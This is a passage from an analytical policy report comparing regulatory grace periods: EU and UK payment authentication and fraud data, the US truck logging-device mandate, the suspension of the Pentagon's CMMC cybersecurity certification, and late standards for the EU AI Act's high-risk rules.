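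In August 2019 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority gave the industry 18 months, until March 2021, to comply. It later extended this to September 2021 because of the pandemic, and then to March 2022 to limit disruption for shops and consumers. British firms had 30 months between the legal date and full enforcement, about twice as long as the EBA had allowed.

### Fraud after the checks began

Card fraud in Europe fell from 0.036 per cent of the value of card payments in 2019 to 0.028 per cent in 2021, according to European Central Bank (ECB) data. Many EU banks started to refuse unauthenticated payments in 2021, so the timing suggests that the authentication rule worked. The pandemic should have raised the rate, because it pushed spending online, where card fraud is more common.

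The link between enforcement and lower fraud is less clear in Britain. Losses from remote card purchases fell from about £453 million in 2020 to about £396 million in 2022, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Most of that fall came in 2021, before full enforcement. Some firms had probably adopted the checks early, but other fraud controls were also improving.

The latest European figures come from the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). It covers 2022 to 2024, when strong customer authentication (SCA) was already routine in the EU, so it cannot compare fraud before and after the requirement. Total payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA) rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed close to 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments. The agencies judge the rule by comparing different kinds of payment. Card payments with SCA had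 less fraud than those without it, and card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require SCA. The previous edition's figure for that difference was ten times, according to an ECB release.

Both comparisons are observational. Banks may exempt a payment because it looks safe, which lowers the fraud rate among payments without SCA and makes the checks look less useful than they are. But payments without SCA also include riskier ones that fall outside the rule, which raises that fraud rate and makes the checks look more useful.

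The comparison with fraud outside the EEA has another weakness, because thieves can move their activity there. Suppose there is €100 of fraud inside the EEA and €100 outside, on equal amounts of spending. If the checks stop €50 of fraud inside and thieves steal that amount outside instead, fraud becomes three times as high outside, although the total has not changed. The rise from ten to 17 could therefore mean that the checks became more effective, that thieves moved abroad or that foreign fraud grew for some other reason.

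The type of fraud is also changing. *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that fraudulent credit transfers rose 24 per cent to €2.5 billion in 2024, while fraudulent card payments rose 4 per cent to €1.3 billion. In many of the fraudulent transfers, the thief tricked the account holder into making the payment. Authentication does little to prevent this, because the real account holder approves the payment. Customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from credit transfer fraud. The EBA found the benefit of SCA less clear for credit transfers than for cards.

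These reports cover only completed payments, so they do not show how many honest purchases were lost because the checks led a bank to refuse the payment or a customer to give up. This is a serious gap, since regulators had allowed the delay mainly to avoid lost sales. European online sales continued to grow in 2021, but the pandemic had changed shopping too much for that growth to show whether Stripe's warning was right.

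### Electronic logbooks for truck drivers

US rules generally let truck drivers drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, after which they must rest for 10 hours. Many drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to lie. An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. In July 2012 Congress passed a law requiring the devices, and the mandate has been contentious ever since (Wade, Suttles and Walters, *Transportation Safety Regulations via the Electronic Logging Device Mandate*, 2021). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued its final rule two years before compliance became mandatory (*Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, Federal Register, 2015).

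Many smaller firms used little of that time. Carriers that missed the deadline risked fines (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers*, 2020). Yet by mid-September 2017, three months before the deadline, only 15 per cent of carriers with 5 to 99 trucks had started to adopt the devices, according to *Effects of the ELD Mandate* (2020), a blog post by the logistics company Spot Inc.

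The duty took effect on 18 December 2017. Until 31 March 2018, inspectors could cite a driver who had no device, but they let the truck continue, and the citation did not count towards the carrier's federal safety score. From 1 April, they could order the driver off the road for ten hours, and the violation counted. The first period was stricter than a true grace period because inspectors could still cite drivers.

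Enforcement of the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate was stricter in some places than others. Lockridge (2017) reported in *ELD Mandate Enforcement Highlights ATA Educational Session* that regulators and inspectors were still answering questions about enforcement at an industry conference two months before the deadline. Some states then let their inspectors decide whether to enforce the mandate at all.

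Carriers that had installed an older type of recorder before the deadline could keep using it until 16 December 2019. This exemption protected firms that had bought equipment early, but it also gave firms without recorders a reason to choose the older type just before the deadline. Trucks with engines from before 2000 are permanently exempt.

### Measuring the two stages

The best evidence on the mandate is *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), which uses data on about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed devices years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck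 Monitoring Devices*.

The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the mandate's effect as the change at small carriers minus the change at large ones. The refrigerator law's separate dates for hospitals and clinics would allow the same kind of comparison.

Compliance with the limits on driving hours improved at each stage. The table's figures for all carriers come from a Supply Chain Dive news summary. The figures for owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, come from the researchers' early account of their results, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* They cover only intentional violations, such as false logs or driving past the limit.

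| Share of inspections that found an hours violation | Before the mandate | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All carriers | 6.0% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Independent owner-operators (intentional violations) | 10.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

More than half of the improvement came during light enforcement: 2.2 of the 3.5 percentage points for all carriers and 2.6 of the 4.6 points for owner-operators. This doesn't prove that mild penalties work nearly as well as harsh ones, because everyone knew that strict enforcement would start in April, and a carrier that bought a device in January may have been preparing for it. Inspectors were also lenient only about missing devices. Once a driver had a device, it recorded hours accurately, and the usual penalties for driving too long still applied.

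Some of the fall may reflect a change in inspections. Spot Inc. notes that inspectors may have looked less closely at drivers who had a working device. Even under strict enforcement, small carriers broke the limits more often than the control group did, perhaps because inspections were too rare to deter every driver.

### Better logs without fewer crashes

The Department of Transportation had estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Scott and his co-authors found that crashes at small carriers, which the mandate affected most, did not fall relative to large carriers and may have risen. Hours violations at single-truck carriers fell by 43 per cent, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 per cent.

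The researchers' early counts show larger changes than the published estimates, but they are less reliable because they don't account for changes in the number of trucks or in how far they travelled. Independent owner-operators committed an average of 248 unsafe driving violations a week in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 in the same period of 2018, an increase of 43.4 per cent. The increase was 18.6 per cent for carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 per cent for large carriers. Weekly crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among owner-operators and fell slightly among large carriers.

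The researchers explain this as "offence displacement", a criminology term for people switching to a different offence when the authorities start to watch the first. Many drivers earn more by covering more miles. A driver who used to drive for 12 hours at an average of 58 miles an hour covered 696 miles. To cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours, the driver must average more than 63. The device records the hours but does not penalise the speed. Research links fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so speeding up to make up for shorter hours could leave the roads more dangerous even though the logs are more accurate.

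Some critics told the researchers that crashes caused by fatigue would have been a fairer test. Balthrop replied that such crashes are hard to identify and that all crash data are noisy, because road conditions and other drivers also affect crashes. In his interview with Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, he therefore put more weight on the violations. Violations are reasonable evidence that drivers were hurrying, but the critics have a point about the purpose of the rule. If tired drivers crashed less and hurried drivers crashed more, an overall crash count would hide both the benefit and the harm.

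The predicted benefit was also small. Large-truck crashes killed more than 4,000 people a year in the US at the time, so preventing 26 deaths would have cut the toll by less than 1 per cent. A study of a few months could cast doubt on a large safety gain, but it could not reliably distinguish the small reduction in deaths that the government had forecast from no effect.

Comparing crashes between the stages shows little about the effect of enforcement, because light enforcement fell in winter and strict enforcement in spring and summer. Spot Inc.'s summary also contradicts itself, reporting that crashes fell below their original level under strict enforcement and later that crash rates rose for carriers of every size.

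The freight market is a bigger problem for the study. Demand for trucks was unusually strong in 2018, and independent drivers, who tend to depend more on short-term prices, had more to gain from rushing than drivers for large firms did. The researchers adjusted for national freight volumes, but that may not account for differences in how small and large carriers responded to the boom. Analysts quoted in Lockridge's *ELD Mandate* (2018) warned that the mandate's effect on the industry might not be clear until freight rates fell. The US government has been unable to confirm whether the mandate improved safety, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

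The researchers suggested more flexible limits on working hours. Small carriers often lose hours waiting for a warehouse to load or unload a truck, whereas large ones can leave a trailer and collect it later. Under strict limits, a small carrier's driver has to make up the lost time on the road. The FMCSA relaxed some of the rules in September 2020, including those on breaks. The mandate had revealed that some drivers could not complete their usual work within the legal hours, which false logs used to hide.

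### What the authorities attached to the delay

| | Online payments in the EU | Online payments in the UK | Truck logging devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal date | September 2019 | September 2019 | December 2017 |
| First end date for leniency | December 2020 | March 2021 | March 2018 |
| Whether it held | Partly; some countries phased in refusals until spring 2021 | No; moved twice, to March 2022 | Yes |
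| Conditions for leniency | Agreed migration plans and milestones | An industry-wide plan | None |
| Main data on results | Progress reports and fraud statistics | Industry fraud statistics | Roadside inspections and crash records |

Truck inspectors announced the April date in August 2017, before the duty applied, and kept to it. The EBA named its end date only after the payment duty had begun. A public end date, such as the one the EU later set for its grace year for general-purpose AI models, helps firms plan but does not ensure that they can be ready. A small carrier could comply by buying a device and learning to use it, but a bank that had done all its own work still depended on thousands of shops. Migration plans and milestones were therefore more useful for payments, where a regulator needed to find out which part of the chain was late, than they would have been for trucks.

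The harm from delay also fell on different people in the two cases. Banks, payment firms and shops, which could install the missing checks, paid for most of the card fraud that those checks might have stopped. In trucking, a carrier that delayed could still falsify its logs and compete with firms that had already paid for devices, while other road users bore any extra risk from tired drivers. A conditional grace period is easier to defend when the firms that benefit from the delay also bear the harm it causes.

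No comparable group in either case faced full enforcement from the first day, so neither case shows whether leniency produced more compliance. But roadside inspections produced similar data before, during and after the period of light enforcement, so researchers could at least measure the change. Germany covered all online card payments two months before France did, so European regulators could have compared monthly figures on fraud and refused payments in the two countries to help show what the last steps achieved and how many legitimate sales they prevented.

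## Self-attestation first, independent checks later

The US Defense Department has no direct view of the computers where its suppliers keep engineering drawings, unlike a roadside inspector, who can see whether a truck has a logging device, or a bank, which knows which payments its customers have authenticated. The department made a security standard binding on those suppliers from the end of 2017, but let them declare their own compliance. Independent checks were supposed to follow, but the department suspended them in July 2026, four months before they were due to become a general requirement.

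### A binding standard with open-ended plans

The standard, SP 800-171, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 110 requirements protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as the drawings for a military part. Some requirements are technical, like multi-factor authentication, where users must give a second proof of identity besides a password. Others are procedural, like reviewing logs and keeping a written security plan.

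A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies to meet the standard. It gave them until 31 December 2017 to do so, and it also binds subcontractors that handle the information.

The clause was less strict than it looked. One of the 110 requirements was for a company to plan how it would correct its deficiencies, and the department accepted a security plan with a list of future corrections as evidence that the company had implemented the standard. The department set no common deadline for making the corrections. A contractor could therefore hold contracts for years without important protections, as long as it had a written plan to add them.

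In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Some had not turned on multi-factor authentication or enforced strong passwords. From late 2020 the department made contractors score themselves and submit the result, but it set no minimum score.

Self-scoring can go wrong even when no one is dishonest. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the programme's private assessors, had to meet the same standard and admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest. The IT staff who fill in the form are reporting on their own work to their bosses, so every gap they record may look like their own failure. The Cyber AB has an interest in arguing for outside assessors, but its admission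 is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the organisation.

### Punishing false declarations

The main legal threat to contractors that attest falsely is the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A contractor that knowingly claims payment while hiding a breach of its contract can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

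A company might save $400,000 by not implementing the standard, but have to pay $4 million if the government proved that it had lied about complying. By Becker's calculation, the company will lie if it thinks the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. Rewards for whistleblowers raise that chance, because a technician who is told to tick a box knows that the answer is false and can report it.

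In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) sets out the allegations, which covered claims for payment between January 2018 and October 2024. The companies allegedly had no proper security plans for much of that time, failed to carry out corrective action plans, and submitted inaccurate assessments. The government did not identify any cyberattack or data breach, so a contractor can face a large bill even if no one exploited its weaknesses.

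The case also shows how slowly this threat works. The alleged breaches began in the first month after the 2017 deadline and lasted almost seven years, and the settlement came two years later. The Act also targets companies that lie or recklessly ignore the truth. It does little about a small manufacturer that scores itself too high because it misunderstands the standard, and it doesn't punish one that truthfully reports a low score. The Cyber AB concluded that self-attestation had failed even with the Act behind it. That is probably fair for the years before 2020, though nobody knows how much worse compliance would have been without the Act.

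### How the certification works

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors met requirements that already bound them. Companies complained that the first version was too complex and that outside assessments would cost too much. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defence supply base, were especially worried. The department announced a simpler version in November 2021, but the rule establishing it was not final until October 2024. A second rule putting it into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025.

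The level that a company needs depends on the information it will handle.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company, every three years |
| 2, certified | Controlled unclassified information related to defence | 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years |
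| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

At Level 2, a company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how much the requirement matters, so its score can fall below zero. A company with at least 88 points can get conditional status, which lets it win contracts while it closes the remaining gaps. The conditional status expires if the company hasn't closed them within 180 days.

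The gaps also have to be minor. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a guide from an accounting firm that sells compliance services, explains that the government's online form will not accept a self-assessment with an open three-point or five-point item. The rule makes a narrow exception for encryption that works but lacks federal validation. A company that meets everything except multi-factor authentication scores 105 and fails, because that requirement is worth five points. A company with 20 one-point gaps scores 90 and may get conditional status, as long as none of the gaps is on the rule's short list of requirements that cannot be postponed. This fixes much of what was wrong with the older plans, which could cover any weakness and had no expiry date.

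The department planned to bring CMMC into contracts over 36 months.

| Phase | Planned start | What new contracts would generally require | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Third-party certificate at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government certificate at Level 3 | Suspended |
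| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The relevant level in every applicable contract | Suspended |

Phase 1 kept self-attestation, which had already failed, but added the minimum score and the limit on open gaps. It also created better evidence. BDO notes that the form records the company's answer on each requirement and that the government keeps the answers for six years. A prosecutor no longer has to argue about how a company arrived at a single total. Still, the department awards the contract before anyone outside the company has checked the answers.

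### Too few assessors, or too few ready companies

Estimates of how many companies need a third-party certificate vary partly because they cover different groups. GAO puts the whole defence supply base at about 200,000 companies. GovWhitePapers says nearly 80,000 need an outside assessment at Level 2, which is close to the department's estimate in its 2024 rule. The head of the Small Business Administration, quoted by GovConWire, said that CMMC affected more than 100,000 small businesses, but many may need only a self-assessment.

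The best counts of assessors come from the department and The Cyber AB. GovWhitePapers' figure of about 70 assessment firms is out of date.

| Date | Assessment firms | Certified assessors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 |
| August 2026 | More than 110 | More than 1,100 |

By August 2026 these firms had issued about 2,000 Level 2 certificates, according to The Cyber AB. That is 2.5 per cent of 80,000. In May a consultant said that about 1 per cent of 100,000 companies had certificates, or roughly 1,000 (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). Both figures could be right if certification sped up before the deadline, but the consultant's number is rounder and his denominator is probably too high.

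Many people in the industry warned that there were far too few assessors, while others argued that assessors had spare capacity because few contractors were ready for them. A rough calculation suggests that both could be true. The rules require at least three certified assessors for each assessment, so 1,100 assessors can form about 366 teams if each works on one team at a time. With 80,000 companies renewing every three years, the teams would have to complete about 2,200 assessments a month, or six each. Since early 2025, assessors have completed only a little over 100 a month in total. Even allowing for part-time assessors and the smaller number available in 2025, some teams probably had spare capacity.

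The shortage of assessors is the better-supported claim about full enforcement. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said there were not enough assessors to do all the evaluations needed by November (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). She was defending the suspension, so she had a reason to stress the problem. But The Cyber AB, which opposed a retreat from outside assessment, also did not expect sufficient capacity until the end of 2028. The shortage might not have been severe on the first day of Phase 2, because companies would have needed certificates only as new contracts came up.

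Spare assessment capacity in the spring can also cause a shortage in the autumn. If contractors expect an extension, they don't book assessments, so assessment firms don't have the income to hire. As the deadline approaches, the shortage gives the government a good reason to extend the deadline. This is the loop in the waiting model, but it now involves assessment firms as well as contractors. The EU had a similar shortage of assessors for medical devices, and compulsory audits of AI developers could cause another.

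The government caused some of the bottleneck. Assessors must pass a background investigation that takes several months, although contractors' employees routinely handle the same information without one. The Cyber AB asked the department to drop this requirement and to allow teams of two. By the figures above, two-person teams would cut the necessary workload from about six to four assessments per team each month.

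In March 2026, GAO found that the department had not documented how it would cope if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials answered that leaders could issue waivers. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and that frequent use could undermine the programme. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, then suspended the requirement for everyone four months later.

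### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July, the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was immediately suspending Phase 2 and all later milestones. It left the Phase 1 self-assessments in force and said it would enforce the 110 requirements through them and "select government-led assessments".

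Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes a companion memo from Michael Duffey, the department's head of acquisition. Duffey told officials to remove third-party and Level 3 requirements from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. The suspension therefore also applied to companies that had already signed contracts with the stricter terms.

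A task force had 60 days to review the programme. Its members came from several of the department's offices, the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name them or say how many there were, but she promised to make the report public. Companies had until 14 August to send their views.

The department made the pause binding on 3 September, eight days before the review was due to end. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a "class deviation", an instruction to contracting officers to depart from the normal purchasing rules, required them to remove third-party assessments. The timing suggests that the department had ruled out a November start whatever the task force concluded, but with two months left, it also had to give its contracting officers some guidance.

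Davies said that the department had reviewed more than 1,100 written responses and that over half favoured a pause and some reform. Companies that found CMMC expensive had the most reason to write in, so the responses are a poor guide to what contractors in general wanted. She concluded from them that a certificate shows only whether a company complied on the day of the assessment, and that CMMC placed too little emphasis on factory-floor machinery. Both criticisms are reasonable, but the first applies at least as strongly to a self-assessment.

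Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in force on 18 November, eight days after Phase 2 should have begun, when Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, spoke at a House hearing. He told legislators that the task force saw clearer marking of sensitive information as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

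### What the cost figures include

The department's main public reason for the suspension was that CMMC was driving small companies out of defence work. It relied on SBA cost estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needs a third-party certificate and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. Other figures are far lower. Lattie's company was quoted just under $200,000. PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, puts the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized business.

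| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SBA, third-party route | $593,800 | Certification of a small business |
| SBA, self-assessment route | About $388,600 | Compliance of a small business |
| Quote to Lattie's company | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, outside assessor and any fixes |
| PreVeil | $30,000–50,000 | Outside assessment only |
| Department, 2021 | $4,042–117,768 | Assessment only, depending on type |

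Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the cost of meeting the standard with the cost of proving compliance. The suspension removes only part of the cost of proving it. Even by the SBA's figures, a small business that moves from third-party assessment to self-assessment saves about $205,000, or 35 per cent, and still has to pay the other 65 per cent. The Cyber AB also thinks that implementing the 110 requirements is by far the largest expense.

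Those requirements have been binding since the end of 2017. A contractor that had met them all along would now have to pay the assessor's fee, produce some extra documentation and perhaps go through a practice assessment. If a company needs several hundred thousand dollars of new equipment and services to pass, either it has only recently started handling sensitive information or it has been falling short for years. High cost estimates therefore partly reflect how little self-attestation achieved. They may still be a good argument for changing the 110 requirements themselves, which the department left alone, because requirements that small manufacturers cannot afford will drive some of them away however the government checks compliance.

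Better marking of information would address the cost more directly. Witnesses at the November hearing said that officials and large contractors often mark too much as sensitive, so companies have to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said she cannot cut the sensitive details out of a drawing before sending it to a heat-treatment specialist, because the specialist needs them. If that specialist cannot afford to meet the standard, her company may lose a supplier that is hard to replace. Witnesses also suggested shared secure systems, where small companies could use sensitive files without building their own protected networks.

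The department could have made any of these repairs without suspending every certificate. It could have started with the largest contracts, much as French and German banks started with the largest payments. It could also have given extra time to any company that had booked an assessment and was still waiting for it. This would have protected those companies from a shortage they had not caused and given the rest a reason to book. But bookings are easy to make and cancel, so the department would have needed a deposit or a signed contract as proof.

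### Whether contractors stopped preparing

The most direct evidence on how contractors reacted is a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 per cent of the organisations surveyed were continuing towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate. The other 21.9 per cent had delayed certification or slowed considerably. About 20 per cent had paused their spending on certification and 3 per cent had cut it, while most reported no change in their wider cybersecurity spending.

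Redspin's sample seems to have been small, since its main percentages all fit a total of 64 respondents, of whom 14 had delayed or slowed down. Even if this were a random sample of contractors, the true share could plausibly be between 13 and 33 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, because companies that answer an assessor's survey are likely to be more interested in certification than the rest.

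The headline figure of 21.9 per cent also counts companies that already had their certificates among those that carried on. These companies could not delay getting one, so including them understates how much the pause slowed the industry down. A better measure is the share of uncertified companies that slowed down, which must be higher than 21.9 per cent. If 20 of the 64 companies already had certificates, for example, 14 of the other 44 slowed down, or 32 per cent.

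Most of the 80,000 companies had no certificate before the pause and may not have been close to one, so a survey of companies that were already preparing is little guide to their readiness. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported on two other industry surveys, sponsored by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which also sell to contractors. If the headline is right that contractors' confidence is rising faster than their ability to prove compliance, that is worrying for a system that again relies on what contractors report about themselves.

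### Who lost by complying early

A company that certified before the suspension spent most of its money on protections it would have needed anyway, so it risked wasting only the cost of the certificate. San Francisco Circuits, a maker of circuit boards, got its Level 2 status on 8 May 2026, about two months before the department dropped the requirement. Suppose a company in that position paid $40,000 for an assessment. The certificate lasts three years, so if the department brings the requirement back after 18 months, the company will have spent $20,000 on a period in which it didn't need a certificate. If the department introduces a different certificate instead, the company could lose the whole $40,000.

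A certified company also loses an advantage over its competitors. In November 2026 it would have been one of a few thousand companies able to bid for many contracts, but now it has to compete with companies that have only assessed themselves. San Francisco Circuits' *CMMC Phase II Is Suspended* urges customers to treat certified and self-assessed companies differently, as one would expect from a company trying to recover some of the value of its certificate.

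Companies that implemented all 110 requirements by 2017 but never bought a certificate may be worse off. They pay the full cost of security but have nothing to distinguish them from a rival that claims the same score without doing the work. A company that never complied can keep the money it saved unless an inspector or whistleblower exposes it.

The assessment firms had invested too. About 80 per cent of them are small businesses, according to The Cyber AB, and each had to pass a government assessment before it could assess anyone else. Unlike contractors, they cannot charge that expense back to the department. The Cyber AB warned that the assessors would not survive another pause like the three years they had spent waiting for the rules. The Cyber AB speaks for those firms, and some would presumably find other auditing work, but the department would still have to rebuild its supply of assessors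 before it could restart Phase 2.

The department could repair some of this damage with little effort. It could extend existing certificates by the length of the pause, or promise that they will count under whatever replaces the current programme. The Cyber AB asked for something like that promise. It would also give companies more reason to certify early next time, because they would know that a delay could not make their certificates worthless.

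### Demands from larger contractors

The suspension directs government officials not to require certificates, but it doesn't stop large "prime" contractors from requiring them of subcontractors. Primes have reasons to keep doing so, because a leak at a small supplier can expose their designs and they must still pass the security clause down the supply chain.

In Redspin's survey, 23.3 per cent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, 39.5 per cent were undecided, and the remaining 37 per cent or so were presumably keeping them. Only 10.6 per cent of subcontractors said that their primes had paused the requirements, while 76.6 per cent had heard nothing. These percentages are only rough, since they appear to rest on 43 primes and 47 subcontractors.

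Some subcontractors probably kept working toward certification because their prime contractors had not told them they could stop. A company that has agreed to get a certificate by a certain date would be unwise to assume that a government announcement releases it from that commitment. Some companies also still see a certificate as a way to win business. Brillient (2026), a technology contractor, announced its Level 2 certificate on 23 November, almost two weeks after the original Phase 2 date, and presented it to agencies and prime contractors as proof of its security.

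This private demand reduces the damage from the department's retreat, but it covers the supply chain unevenly. A prime can insist on a certificate when it has several suppliers to choose from, but it has less power over the only company that can heat-treat a particular part, where a security failure may matter most. No customer now requires the prime itself to have a certificate, except perhaps one outside the department.

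For companies beyond the reach of such demands, deterrence depends largely on the government-led assessments that the department kept. The government would not need to inspect the whole industry to deter false declarations, even if, as the Cyber AB argues, it cannot build an inspection force large enough to do so. If inspectors visited 800 of the 80,000 companies at random each year, each company would face only a 1 per cent chance of a visit. If they instead spent half their visits on the 2,000 companies with the least plausible scores, the chance for those companies would be at least 20 per cent. This applies Harrington's idea of sorting companies by their record, and the requirement-by-requirement answers from Phase 1 give the department much of the data it would need.

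## Deadlines that arrive before the standards and assessors do

The US defence contractors in the last section had a finished standard to work from. The EU set a date for its main duties on high-risk AI systems before anyone had written the standards, and as the date approached, many of the authorities and assessors were not yet in place either. An amendment postponed the duties in July 2026, six days before they were due to apply.

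### Who writes the detail

Since 1985, EU legislators have regulated many products by writing broad "essential requirements" and leaving the engineering detail to standards bodies. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or how much is enough.

Three organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write European standards when the Commission requests them. CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, where companies, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs have to agree on the text. Commission staff take part in the working groups and check the drafts, according to slides published by the Council of the EU.

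According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the law before citing it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, systems that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must assume that these systems meet the requirements it covers unless the authorities can show otherwise. For high-risk AI, those requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, according to the Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies, and range from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity.

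Without a standard, a company must persuade the authority that its own method is good enough. Suppose two firms sell software that ranks job applicants. One tests its software on 500 past applications and the other on 50,000, and they measure accuracy differently. Neither can know in advance whether an authority will accept its results, and authorities in two countries may disagree.

Late standards also create more work for assessors, because a missing standard can force companies to use an assessor they would not otherwise have needed. A company that sells remote biometric identification may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an independent assessor approved by a national government. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's amending law, sets a similar condition for makers of regulated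 products. If product law lets them avoid outside assessment by following standards, they can do so only if they have also applied standards or substitutes covering all the AI requirements.

### Medical devices and radio equipment

The EU had already moved deadlines for both reasons. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required manufacturers to get new certificates from notified bodies, which also needed new approval under tougher rules. The regulation applied from May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, but many devices with old certificates could stay on sale until May 2024. By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued only 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, so hospitals risked losing devices that had nothing wrong with them.

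In March 2023 legislators extended the transition to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To keep the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024, sign a contract with one by September 2024 and leave the device's design and purpose largely unchanged.

For radio equipment, the main problem was that the standards were late. The Commission had set cybersecurity rules for internet-connected devices, such as phones and baby monitors, to apply from 1 August 2024. The standards bodies needed longer, so in 2023 the Commission postponed the rules by a year. If it had kept the original date, manufacturers would have had no cited standards to follow, and all of them would have needed a notified body to assess their products.

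The Commission cited the three standards in January 2025, six months before the new deadline, and the deadline did not move again. But the Commission attached restrictions. For example, a device that lets its user go without a password does not get the presumption of conformity, so its manufacturer still needs an assessor. A single extension was enough because the standards were already well advanced. The shortage of medical-device assessors was harder to fix, since each body had to hire specialists and win approval before it could issue a certificate.

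### What was missing from the AI rules

The AI Act originally set a compliance deadline of 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The original deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, was 2 August 2027.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the Act, and wanted them by April 2025, so the standards bodies were working out the details of a law that was still changing. They missed the deadline, and the Commission issued a new request with a later one.

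In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on some drafts that had passed public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decision covered six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of finishing them in the last quarter of 2026. Even the accelerated plan would have missed the August deadline.

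If a draft skips the vote, the committee leaves the consultation comments for the next edition, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is published. A company that follows the first edition may soon have to adapt to a second. As in the waiting model, firms have a reason to wait until the specification is settled.

Companies also had little to prepare from. In early 2026 only the draft on quality management had completed public consultation, and the other main drafts were confidential. Only companies with experts on the committee could see how the text was developing. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, criticised the secrecy of the process and called for more openness.

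The Commission's own fallbacks were late as well. It can write "common specifications" when standards bodies fail to deliver, but the European Union listed both these and alternative guidance as delayed. Guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due on 2 February 2026. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission opened a consultation on a draft on 19 May. Some companies were therefore still unsure whether the high-risk duties covered them, less than eleven weeks before these were due to apply.

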